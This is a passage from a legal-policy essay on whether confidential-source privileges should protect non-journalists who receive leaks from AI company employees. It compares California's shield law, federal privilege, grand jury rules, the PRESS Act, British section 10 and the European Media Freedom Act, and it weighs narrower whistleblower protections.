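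### In a California court

In California, a company that has not yet served a defendant needs a judge's permission before it can question anyone. This gives the recipient an early chance to object. In Apple's search for the Asteroid leaker, the California Court of Appeal let the website writers challenge Apple's demands once a judge had authorised them, before Apple had subpoenaed the writers.

The newsletter writer has to prove that he meets every requirement of the shield law, but two years of weekly issues should be enough. Because he isn't a party, the company's long search makes no difference. The company's lawyers might cite a 2013 decision described in *9th Circuit*, a guide by Boutrous, Dore and colleagues to that circuit's law on reporter's privilege. In that case, a federal judge in Arizona held that California's shield law did not cover a blogger who published her own work and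 showed no connection to a journalistic organisation. The ruling doesn't bind California's courts, and it is hard to reconcile with the Apple decision, which protected people who ran their own websites.

The company can't get the messages from the writer's email provider instead. In the Apple case, the court held that the federal Stored Communications Act prevented Apple from using a civil subpoena to get PowerPage's emails from its email host. That holding didn't depend on whether PowerPage was doing journalism, so it should help all four recipients if they used private accounts. It wouldn't help the evaluator if he had saved the memo on a laptop the company lent him.

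The advocacy group's staff member has to show that the group's reports are a periodical. If they are numbered, share a title and keep returning to the same companies, he can argue that they are a recurring news publication. The company will argue that each one is a monograph, which the shield law doesn't cover. One advocate, the animal-welfare writer Nathan Winograd, invoked both the shield law and the First Amendment privilege when the animal rights group PETA asked a California court to make him name sources who had worked for PETA.

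If the shield law doesn't cover the staff member, he can still claim the qualified privilege that California courts derive from the federal and state constitutions. The company's search and the importance of the name to its case would count against him. But California judges may protect a source even when the company has no other way to identify her, if the subject is of great public importance and she faces a substantial risk of harm. This case fits that description well, because the leak concerns a shortened test for biological weapons and the engineer would probably lose her job.

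The company's best argument rests on the design detail. In the Apple case, the judges compared publishing computer code to publishing a secret recipe for breakfast cereal, and the Asteroid articles to revealing a plan to launch a new cereal. They thought the public had a stronger interest in the plan. By the same reasoning, the shortened test is much more newsworthy than the design detail, and the staff member was wise to leave the detail out. But the engineer still gave it to him, and the company is suing over that disclosure.

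The safety researcher had no publication when the memo arrived, so he probably can't use the shield law. He could try to rely on the engineer's right to speak anonymously. According to Justia's *Glassdoor, Inc. v. Superior Court* (2017), the technology company Machine Zone sued an employee over a review on Glassdoor, a website where people rate their employers. The court let Glassdoor defend the employee's anonymity and ruled that Machine Zone had not produced enough evidence that the review disclosed confidential information.

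This argument probably fails here. The company can show a judge the memo, under seal if necessary, and point to the sentence about the design. The engineer also sent a private message instead of posting a review, so the judge might decide that the rule doesn't apply. If the memo had been only about the test, the company would have had a harder time showing that it contained a trade secret.

The evaluator's organisation may publish reports often enough to count as a periodical. But the shield law protects sources of information that someone obtains for publication, and the evaluator had promised not to publish this kind of information without the company's consent.

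### In federal court

The company can probably strip the newsletter writer of the shield law's protection by adding a federal claim. The Ninth Circuit confirmed in 2016 that federal privilege law governs cases that combine federal and state claims. The writer could cite a 1981 decision, listed by Boutrous and colleagues, in which a trial judge in Los Angeles applied California's shield law to the state claims and federal law to the rest. That approach doesn't help when both sets of claims depend on the same source's name.

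The writer easily passes the intent-to-publish test, but the balancing test is a problem for him because the company has questioned 60 people and still has no defendant. In *Farr v. Pitchess* (1975), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order against a reporter in similar circumstances. A judge wanted to know which lawyer in a murder case had broken a gag order by giving the reporter a witness statement. The reporter had to answer only after every surviving lawyer had denied under oath being the source.

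His one good remaining argument is that a judge could refuse to order disclosure even if satisfied with the company's search for other sources, because Norris described such a search as the minimum a company must show. The Ninth Circuit requires judges to weigh the competing interests, and as of 2022 it had no formal test for confidential sources. The writer could ask the judge to consider the value of his article, which the D.C. Circuit would not do for Catherine Herridge. He would probably still lose, because without the name the company can't pursue a claim that may be valid.

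The company might also cite a 1980 Arizona decision, which held that the privilege does not cover information that a source had no right to provide and a reporter had no right to publish. If judges applied that rule broadly to trade secrets, the privilege would protect very few people who receive leaks from companies. The writer can reply that he published only the news about the test. Even if he wins, he may have to pay his own lawyer. In 2021 a federal judge in Arizona protected a media organisation's recordings but refused to make the other side pay the organisation's legal fees.

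The staff member faces the same balancing test, but he may not qualify for the privilege in the first place. In 2020 a federal judge in California rejected a journalist's claim to the privilege because the journalist had encouraged the public to stop supporting the organisation he was investigating, which the judge said "goes beyond reporting". If the group's report ends by asking readers to cancel their subscriptions to the company's products, the company will quote that decision. The judge seems to have gone too far, since newspapers also publish editorials about the people they investigate. The group could still make its case easier by putting the request to cancel in a separate document.

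The judge can rule against the researcher without considering how hard the company looked, because the researcher was giving technical advice when he received the memo. He could argue that his newsgathering began with the memo, but the two-month delay makes that hard to believe. The evaluator's agreement makes it even harder for him to show that he meant to publish.

### Before a grand jury

The differences between the four recipients matter very little to a grand jury. The Ninth Circuit upheld an order that Glassdoor identify eight anonymous reviewers in *In re Grand Jury Subpoena, No. 16-03-217* (Tallman, 2017). Prosecutors were investigating possible fraud by a contractor that ran healthcare programmes for veterans, and the reviewers seemed to have worked there. The court held that the First Amendment does not give reporters "or anyone else" a privilege to refuse to cooperate with a good-faith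 grand jury investigation. To appeal, Glassdoor had agreed to a contempt order of $5,000 a day, which the trial judge put on hold.

The staff member might argue that naming the engineer would violate her freedom to associate with his group. Tallman doubted that Glassdoor's users were an association, because they were strangers who posted separate opinions. The engineer has a closer relationship with the advocacy group, but Tallman applied the same good-faith test to speech and association, so a stronger associational claim probably wouldn't change the result.

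All four recipients can still object to questions that have little to do with the alleged crime. In *Bursey v. United States* (1972), a grand jury investigating a threat to President Nixon asked people at the Black Panthers' newspaper who edited it, laid it out and distributed it. The Ninth Circuit ruled that they didn't have to answer. The staff member could use that decision if prosecutors asked who funded his group or who its other sources were, but not to withhold the name of the person who sent the memo.

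A recipient could also refuse to answer under the Fifth Amendment if a truthful answer might incriminate him, but not just to protect the engineer. Prosecutors can usually overcome that refusal by giving him immunity.

### If the company has not searched its own logs

In federal court, the newsletter writer and the staff member would probably win, at least for now. The Apple decision gives an idea of how much a company has to do to find the leaker itself. Apple had searched its email servers and checked who opened the file on a secure server, but that wasn't enough because a leaker could have used a portable drive or a private email account.

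The biotechnology company Genentech, which supported Apple, complained that such investigations traumatise a workforce. The judges replied that Apple could decide how far to inconvenience its employees, but could not shift the burden to journalists. The AI company doesn't have to question all 400 people. A federal judge in California said in 2003 that a plaintiff looking for a source in the Justice Department need not depose everyone there, but must make some reasonable attempt to find the source. A well-organised AI company might search its logs in a few weeks and then return to court.

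The researcher and the evaluator would gain less. Judge Norris wrote that without a privilege, no discovery rule required the U-Haul founder's sons to question their father before they questioned the author who had interviewed him. Judge Kleinfeld thought the trial judge should have used his discretion to require this anyway. The researcher can ask for the same treatment but has no right to it.

The missing search doesn't affect the newsletter writer's protection in a California court, and a grand jury can ignore it.

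### If the company sues the recipient

In a California court, the shield law would still protect the newsletter writer from contempt, but he could lose the lawsuit for refusing to name the engineer. Her name might also help the company prove that he had reason to know the memo was secret, although the word "confidential" on every page might be enough.

In federal court, the First Amendment privilege would survive. Corley (2019) considered a defamation suit against a news organisation and its reporters in *Planet Aid, Inc. et al v. Reveal, Center for Investigative Reporting*. Boutrous and colleagues report that she applied the privilege even though they were defendants, because plaintiffs would otherwise add reporters to their lawsuits to get around it. She still ordered disclosure of some conversations.

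If the company sued the writer, he could also ask the judge to dismiss the federal claim. The law firm McGuireWoods describes a 2022 decision in *Resolute Forest Products v. Greenpeace* in which a court had dismissed the only federal claim, so California privilege law governed the rest of the case. If the writer got the same result, he could use the shield law again. The company might therefore do better to leave him out of the lawsuit.

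The evaluator is the easiest to sue because he signed a contract, so the company could claim breach of contract without proving that the memo contained a trade secret. But so far he has only shown the company its own information in a draft, and it is hard to see how that harmed the company.

### If the promise of confidentiality came after the memo

Suppose the engineer sends the memo without conditions and asks for anonymity the next day. California's shield law would still protect the newsletter writer, because it covers sources whether or not anyone promised to keep their names secret.

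In federal court, the late promise might weaken his case slightly. The privilege can cover material that nobody gave in confidence, but Norris wrote that a lack of confidentiality reduces the interest in protecting it. For confidential sources, the Ninth Circuit has looked favourably on a Second Circuit test that requires the name to be necessary or critical to the claim. That test is stricter than the Ninth Circuit's own test for other material, but the name would probably meet either one in a lawsuit to find a leaker.

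The writer could also argue that the engineer expected anonymity from the beginning. Norris thought the important question was whether a source reasonably expected protection even after publication. The engineer used her own phone and sent the memo to someone who regularly quotes unnamed employees, so a judge could infer that she reasonably expected that protection.

A recipient's standard terms could undermine that argument. Tallman thought Glassdoor's users had a weaker claim to anonymity because its privacy policy warned that it might identify them in response to a subpoena. A similar warning on a tip page could have the same effect, which would unfortunately penalise recipients for being honest about the limits of their promises.

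### If the recipient told only a legislator

If the newsletter writer gave the memo to a state senator and never meant to publish anything, he would probably lose the First Amendment privilege. He might also lose the shield law's protection, since it covers sources of information obtained for publication. He would be in a much better position if he had accepted the memo for an article and later dropped the story.

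The staff member would have the same trouble with both protections. His group could use the associational privilege to protect its internal discussions about using the memo to campaign for a bill, but probably not the engineer's name. The researcher was already likely to lose, and he could no longer support his claim with even a late decision to publish. The evaluator would be worse off because he would have given confidential information to an outsider, and the company would have a much stronger contract claim against him.

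This would matter only if the company learned of the leak. With no article or report to read, it might not find out until the senator asked at a public hearing why a 30-day test had taken only 5 days.

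## Whether protection should follow the activity or the profession

In the worked example, the newsletter writer and the safety researcher received the same memo from the same engineer, and both told the public about the shortened test. A California court would let the writer keep her name secret but would probably make the researcher reveal it. People who want wider coverage think the law should treat the two alike. Their argument goes roughly like this:

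1. Some people have information the public needs, and will share it only with someone who can keep their names secret.
2. The public benefits when they share it.
3. People outside the press now collect and publish some of this information.
4. The law should therefore protect anyone who does this work, whatever their job.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption, which supporters don't always state, that protecting more people would do more good than the lost evidence would do harm.

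### Do sources stay silent without a privilege?

Press groups have argued for decades that sources stop talking when courts can question reporters, but there is little evidence of how often this happens. In 1971 the law professor Vince Blasi surveyed 975 reporters. Slightly more than half relied on regular confidential sources for at least 10% of their stories. Of those, 8% could say with some certainty that the threat of subpoenas had harmed their work, and another 11% were unsure whether it had. Justice White cited these figures in *Branzburg*.

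These figures may be too low, because reporters don't hear from people who decide not to call. But reporters also had a reason to exaggerate the problem, and few did. RonNell Andersen Jones, another law professor, later found that 761 news organisations had received 3,062 subpoenas in 2006. Her count covers all newsgathering material, not just confidential sources, and it can't measure how many people kept quiet.

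Recipients of leaks can also become afraid to publish. In 2005, around the time Judith Miller went to jail, the editor of the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* said his paper was holding back two investigative stories based on leaked documents because of the risk of subpoenas. A researcher with no legal department has even more reason to withhold findings based on leaks.

AI employees have sometimes talked without any reliable protection, as Tyler Johnston's sources did for *The OpenAI Files*. Many of them probably worry more about their employer's logs than about a subpoena to the person they talk to. So some sources will speak even if the law doesn't back a promise of confidentiality. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Pass the PRESS Act*, a form letter to members of Congress, claims only that "many" sources need confidentiality to speak safely, which is more plausible than claiming that all sources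 need legal protection to speak at all.

A dependable privilege would probably lead some more sources to come forward, mainly cautious ones who consult a lawyer first. AI engineers may be more likely than most workers to do this, since they can afford a lawyer and may have a lot of equity to lose. But the lawyer would warn them that a qualified privilege often fails in a lawsuit over a leak. Nobody seems to have measured this for people who talk to researchers or advocacy groups.

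### What the public gains from recipients outside the press

In September 2026, federal prosecutors were investigating allegedly fraudulent payments by the Los Angeles Clippers to the basketball player Kawhi Leonard. They had opened the case after the podcaster Pablo Torre used confidential sources to report on the payments, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Pablo Torre shows why we need the PRESS Act*. The government was using a journalist's work to look for crimes while it subpoenaed other journalists for their sources. But Torre is a journalist, so his case supports protecting new formats more than new occupations.

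*The OpenAI Files* is a better example for AI, because an advocacy group produced it from confidential interviews. METR's report on the Hugging Face breach also informed the public, though METR had OpenAI's permission to investigate. The established press still does much of this work. The *New York Times* revealed that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring. A skeptic could reasonably argue that an engineer who wants protection should go to a newspaper.

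The usual reply is that a newspaper may lack the technical skill to assess an engineer's claim. That is a good reason to let reporters consult specialists in confidence, but a weaker reason to give specialists a separate privilege. The case for a separate privilege is stronger when the engineer would refuse to go to a reporter at all, as some would.

The benefit also depends on whether the information is true and important. Yanping Chen, whom prosecutors never charged, could fairly say that the leak of her FBI file harmed her without doing the public much good. A rule that protects an activity would also protect bad leaks, as the current rule for journalists does.

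### The lonely pamphleteer

White objected in *Branzburg* that judges would have to decide who qualified for the privilege. He wrote that press freedom belongs to "the lonely pamphleteer who uses carbon paper or a mimeograph" as much as to a large publisher. He added that lecturers, pollsters, novelists, academic researchers and dramatists also inform the public, and that almost any author could claim to rely on confidential sources who would stay silent without protection.

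White took this as a reason to give nobody a constitutional privilege. Supporters of wider coverage agree with him about the pamphleteer but conclude that the law should protect everyone who does journalistic work. His argument isn't a very strong objection to a statute, because he said himself that Congress could make a privilege as narrow or as broad as it thought necessary. Judges have also spent decades deciding who qualifies under the intent-to-publish test and state shield laws, and they have managed to apply them despite some odd decisions.

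A definition based on activity still leaves a judge with hard questions, such as whether a researcher was gathering information for the public or just getting help with code. Employment is easier to check, but if protection depends on it, whoever decides which employers count as news organisations has some power over the press, which a government could use against its critics.

A 2013 Senate bill would have combined the two approaches. It would have protected people with a history of employment in journalism or a substantial record of freelance work, and let a judge extend protection to others when the interests of justice required it. Senator Dianne Feinstein had said she couldn't support a bill that gave a special privilege to everyone with a blog. The judge's discretion would have helped some unusual recipients of confidential information, but a source couldn't have known in advance whether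 the judge would use it.

### The evidence that other people would lose

Every privilege makes some cases harder to prove. Chen couldn't identify the leaker even after a long search. Stern (2026), in *The Supreme Court Has a Chance to Defend Confidential Sources*, argued that confidentiality is too important to sacrifice for one person's "economic recovery". This understates Chen's interest, because the Privacy Act does little to restrain officials if they can leak a private file to a reporter and never face a court.

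Wider coverage would make this worse, because a malicious official could leak to any friend with a newsletter. Congress could reduce the harm by letting a plaintiff win against the agency if she proves that the material came from its files, without having to identify the leaker. That wouldn't help a company that is suing to find out who leaked.

The more people a privilege covers, the weaker legislators and judges may want it to be. For this reason, New Jersey's highest court was careful about who could claim an absolute privilege. A broad but qualified privilege would still have some value, because it would force companies to search elsewhere before they question outsiders. But the newsletter writer in the worked example qualifies for the First Amendment privilege and would probably still lose in federal court. If the safety researcher qualified too, he would probably lose at the next stage.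 So a reform that changes only who is covered would do little to protect the source of a leak once her employer has made a serious search.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A company might object that wider coverage would make leaking trade secrets safer. The privilege wouldn't make the leak lawful, and the company could still sue the engineer if it found her by other means. But the company would lose one way of finding her, and some employees would be less afraid to leak.

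The House of Representatives addressed this objection in a shield bill it passed in 2007. Under the bill, a judge could have ordered a journalist to identify someone who had leaked a trade secret in violation of federal criminal law, but only if the public interest in disclosure outweighed the public interest in newsgathering. Without that condition, the exception would be too broad, since companies can find something commercially sensitive in most internal documents. With the condition, a judge could protect an engineer who revealed that a weapons test had been shortened and order a journalist to identify one who revealed only a model's architecture, though neither engineer would know the outcome beforehand.

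Dangerous technical details raise a more serious problem. If an engineer sends a small nonprofit a file explaining how a model helped to design a pathogen, the risk begins when the file arrives, before anyone sends a subpoena. A broader privilege could encourage her to send it. She can usually describe the danger without the file, and a sensible recipient would tell her to do so. But a law that withdrew the privilege from recipients who mishandled such files would expose the engineer because of the recipient's mistake.

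### Advocates who protect their allies

White also worried that criminals might set up a newspaper to keep a grand jury from questioning them. Similarly, a company might secretly fund a newsletter to collect leaks from a competitor's staff. The newsletter could publish a few, pass the rest to its funder, and claim a privilege when the competitor's lawyers demand information. OpenAI voiced a milder version of this suspicion about the nonprofits in 2025, although the groups that gave public answers denied taking Musk's money.

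Protecting only professional journalists wouldn't prevent this, because the newsletter could hire them. Respectable newspapers also have owners with interests in the companies they cover. Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns the *Washington Post*, and Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

The Second Circuit's requirement of independence in *Chevron v. Berlinger* deals with the problem more directly. A statute could deny protection when someone with a stake in the subject controls what the recipient publishes. It could also protect only information gathered for the public, which would exclude anything passed only to the funder. Courts would have to examine funding to apply such a rule, but they could do so privately to keep the names of ordinary donors from the competitor.

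### The PRESS Act

The most ambitious American proposal, the *Protect Reporters from Exploitative State Spying Act* (PRESS Act), defines journalists by what they do. In the version the House passed on January 18, 2024, a "covered journalist" is someone who "regularly gathers, prepares, collects, photographs, records, writes, edits, reports, investigates, or publishes" information of public interest to share with the public. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press called this a "broad, functional definition". The 2007 bill listed similar activities but, unlike the PRESS Act, protected only people who did them for a substantial part of their livelihood or for substantial financial gain.

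The bill would also be much stronger than the First Amendment privilege. In matters arising under federal law, courts and agencies could make a covered journalist identify a source only if this was necessary to prevent terrorism against the United States or identify the people behind it, or to prevent a threat of imminent violence, significant bodily harm or death. The bill has no balancing test and no exception for trade secrets. A company couldn't overcome the privilege by questioning 60 employees, and it would bind grand juries too. Under the bill, Catherine Herridge could almost certainly have kept her source's name secret.

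The word "regularly" would make it hard for a researcher who publishes once a year to qualify. The bill also protects a source's identity only when the information came as part of journalism, which it defines as work done for the public. A researcher who had been asking an engineer for technical advice could therefore face much the same argument as under the intent-to-publish test.

The bill has other gaps. It wouldn't stop the government from investigating a journalist suspected of a crime, and prosecutors might say they suspected a researcher who had kept a company's confidential file. It doesn't apply to defamation claims under state law. If a company sued an engineer only for breach of contract, the case might not arise under federal law, and then the bill wouldn't help a recipient whom the state's shield law doesn't cover.

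Similar limits would apply to government demands for a journalist's records from phone and internet companies. The government would have to tell the journalist about the demand and let them contest it, unless a judge allowed a delay of up to 45 days, which the judge could extend. Prosecutors can often use these records to find out whom a journalist has been talking to without going through the journalist. In July 2026, according to Sisak and colleagues, the government had subpoenaed the phone records of several *New York Times* journalists and some of their relatives.

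An earlier version of the bill passed the House in 2022 and stalled in the Senate (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *RCFP urges US Senate to pass PRESS Act*, 2022). After the 2024 version reached the Senate, President-elect Trump wrote that Republicans "MUST KILL THIS BILL", according to The Intercept (2024). On December 10, Senator Tom Cotton blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent. Kennedy's *PRESS Act*, a collection of posts on his media blog, quotes Cotton's warning that senators would become accomplices of "deep-state leakers, traitors and criminals".

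Cotton was right that the bill would stop prosecutors from questioning reporters about most leaks of classified information. But he overstated what prosecutors would lose, since the Justice Department convicted Jeffrey Sterling without James Risen's testimony. Supporters gave a good reason for a statute in an October 2024 letter published by the Committee to Protect Journalists (2024). They warned that the Justice Department could change its own limits on subpoenas whenever it liked, and it did so the following year.

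The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025, so supporters must start again in both chambers. It was still not law in November 2026, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *How Do We Aggressively Lobby for Press Freedom Legislation*, Trevor Timm, the foundation's director, had described the 2024 campaign as almost successful and advised press groups to hire more lobbyists.

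A separate bill from March 2026, the Privacy Protection Updates Act, would strengthen the 1980 law on searches of reporting material, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ endorses updated reporter privacy protection bill* (2026). The bill responds to the raid on a *Washington Post* reporter's home but wouldn't create a privilege against subpoenas.

### Britain protects the person responsible for a publication

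Since 1981, British law has protected sources without defining a journalist. Section 10 of the *Contempt of Court Act 1981* bars courts from requiring "a person" to disclose the source of information in a publication "for which he is responsible", unless disclosure is necessary in the interests of justice or national security, or to prevent disorder or crime. The Act defines a publication as one addressed to the public or any section of it, so it would probably cover a post on a specialist forum but not a private briefing to a politician.

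Section 10 protects only a person responsible for the publication. In 2001 a High Court judge refused to apply it to two financial websites that hosted an anonymous critic's posts, because the websites took no responsibility for what users wrote. Someone who wrote an article would have had a much better claim.

Section 10 allows a broad range of people to claim protection, but its exception for "the interests of justice" can include an employer's wish to find a leaker. In 1989 William Goodwin, a trainee reporter at *The Engineer*, learned from a source that a software company was in financial trouble. The company thought the information came from a missing copy of its business plan. It got an injunction against publication and then demanded Goodwin's notes. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that section 10 could cover an article he hadn't yet published, but still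 ordered disclosure. He refused, and a court fined him £5,000.

In *Goodwin v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held by 11 votes to 7 that Britain had violated Goodwin's freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges reasoned that without protection, "sources may be deterred from assisting the press" (quoted in English PEN's *Protection of Journalistic Sources*). They held that a court could order disclosure only if there was an overriding public interest. An injunction already kept the company's plans out of the press, and its remaining wish to unmask a disloyal employee, claim compensation and prevent other leaks did not justify disclosure.

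*Goodwin* protects a leaker much better than most American law, which usually gives heavy weight to a company's need for the name. British courts have applied the decision cautiously. i-law, a legal database, describes a case in which a hospital employee leaked 17 pages of medical information about the murderer Ian Brady, and an intermediary sold it to the *Mirror*. In 2002 the House of Lords ordered the newspaper to name the intermediary because it was important to keep patients' records confidential. The intermediary was a freelance journalist, Robin Ackroyd. In 2007 the Court of Appeal refused to make him name his own source, so after years in court the hospital still didn't know who had leaked the records.

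English judges also expect a company to do its own search for the leaker. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, one court refused to make a journalist reveal who had leaked legal advice, partly because the leak was a "one-off infringement" of confidentiality. The court also thought someone should have tried to identify the source by other means first.

### The European Union protects a professional service

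The European Union's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) comes closer to protecting a profession. Under Article 4, member states may require media service providers or their editorial staff to identify sources only if the law allows it, it is proportionate, and an overriding public interest justifies it in the particular case. A judge or another independent authority must normally approve it first. These rules have applied since August 8, 2025, according to *The European Media Freedom Act*, a guide by the law firm PLMJ.

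Under the Act, a media service provider must offer programmes or press publications to the public as a "professional activity" and take editorial responsibility for them. The preamble includes freelancers but excludes material that users upload to online platforms, unless they do so professionally and normally for some kind of payment. It also excludes corporate communication and promotional material. The Act takes its definition of a press publication from a copyright directive that excludes scientific and academic journals, so professors' articles in those journals don't count.

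Article 4 of the European Media Freedom Act protects some people who aren't journalists. It covers anyone who might know a source's identity through a regular or professional relationship with a media service provider or its staff. If a newspaper in Dublin regularly asks a safety researcher to check leaked test results, he could be protected even though he publishes nothing. The article wouldn't help him if a source came to him first and no newspaper was involved. American legislators could copy this rule without deciding whether researchers are journalists.

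The Act also requires each member state to arrange for an independent body to help people exercise these rights. Where no such body exists, people may turn to a self-regulatory body. The preamble suggests this help could be legal or financial. Member states may protect more people than the Act requires, so a researcher's protection depends partly on national law.

Here is how the recipients in the worked example might fare under each law if they received the same memo. The answers are fairly uncertain for everyone except the newsletter writer.

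| Recipient | PRESS Act | Section 10 in Britain | European Media Freedom Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter writer | Covered, since he publishes every week | Covered, since he is responsible for the article | Covered, since he lives on subscriptions and controls the content |
| Advocacy group's staff member | Probably covered if three or four reports a year count as regular work | Probably covered if he is responsible for the report | Doubtful, since a court could treat the report as the group's promotional material |
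| Safety researcher | Doubtful, since he received the memo while giving advice | Arguable, since he later took responsibility for a public post | Probably not covered, since he posted on a forum without pay |
| Contracted evaluator | Doubtful, since he had agreed not to publish this kind of information | Doubtful, since only a draft for the company mentions it | Probably not covered, since his main business is testing models |

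### NGOs and bloggers as public watchdogs

The European Court of Human Rights has gone further than the European Union in comparing other groups with the press, but in a case about access to information rather than source protection. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, was studying how police chose public defenders. Two police departments refused to give it the lawyers' names and the number of times each had been appointed. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016), the court ruled that this refusal violated the group's rights under Article 10.

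The judges considered whether the group wanted the information to inform the public as a "watchdog". The court had already recognised NGOs in this role and noted the importance of academic researchers, as Strasbourg Observers (2016) explained. The judges now added that bloggers and people with large social media followings might also count as watchdogs, in a passage quoted in Media Defence's *The European Court of Human Rights and Access to Information*.

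A lawyer for an AI safety group would quote that sentence in a dispute over a source. If *Goodwin* protects sources so that the press can act as a watchdog, the same reasoning should help others who do that job. But *Magyar Helsinki* was about obtaining information from the state, and the Court doesn't appear to have extended it to source protection.

*Gillberg v. Sweden* (2012) suggests that the European Court of Human Rights might hesitate to extend journalists' source protection to researchers. A professor of child psychiatry had promised confidentiality to families in a study and refused to let two other researchers see the data, despite a court order. He compared himself to a journalist protecting a source. The Court rejected his claim, partly because the data belonged to his university. An independent researcher who owns her notes could distinguish her case from *Gillberg* more easily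 than a professor could.

The Council of Europe, the international organisation behind the Convention, took a broader approach in its 2000 recommendation on source protection, which defines a journalist as anyone "regularly or professionally engaged" in collecting information and giving it to the public through mass communication. This definition is close to the PRESS Act's and would include an unpaid blogger who publishes often. The recommendation doesn't bind courts, although the European Court has cited it.

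### Narrower options

Congress or a state could instead base protection on the kind of information disclosed. If an AI worker reasonably believed the information showed a serious danger to the public, anyone who received it in confidence could refuse to name the worker. The recipient wouldn't have to publish anything, so the law would cover the safety researcher who was giving advice and the newsletter writer who told only a state senator. Companies would also have less reason to fear that outsiders could protect the source of every kind of leak.

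Such a law would not cover information that matters for other reasons. The exit terms that threatened Daniel Kokotajlo's equity endangered nobody's life, but the public had good reason to know about them. A judge would also need to know what the engineer had said before deciding whether the privilege applied, and a detailed account could identify her. If legislators copied SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, she would have to estimate casualties before she could trust a promise of confidentiality. The law would work better if it protected her based on her reasonable belief, with no minimum number of casualties.

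Contracted evaluators might do better with a separate protected channel, similar to one American hospitals already have. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals and their staff can report safety problems to organisations on a federal list. The reports are privileged in most court cases, and a hospital may not punish an employee for making one in good faith. A similar law could let AI employees report to approved evaluators and forbid companies to demand the names of those who do. It would protect conversations unrelated to journalism, and legislators could require evaluators to store dangerous files securely.

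The weakness of this option is the power it gives to whoever approves the evaluators. A government that disliked an evaluator's findings could revoke its approval, and companies would lobby for evaluators they found easy to work with. The hospital law also keeps much of what it protects confidential, so an AI version would need to let evaluators publish their conclusions. Newsletter writers, advocacy groups and unapproved researchers would get no protection, even though they are the people an engineer would want to reach if she thought the approved evaluator had ignored her.

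Another option is to require a company to get a judge's permission before it asks any outsider for material that would identify a confidential source. The company would have to produce evidence for its claim and show that it had searched its own records, and it would pay the recipient's legal costs if the judge refused. This would especially help a group as small as The Midas Project, because nobody would have to prove they were a journalist and the company would have to do most of the work. The rule wouldn't restrain grand juries unless Congress extended it to them, and a company that had a sound claim and had searched its records thoroughly would still get the source's name.
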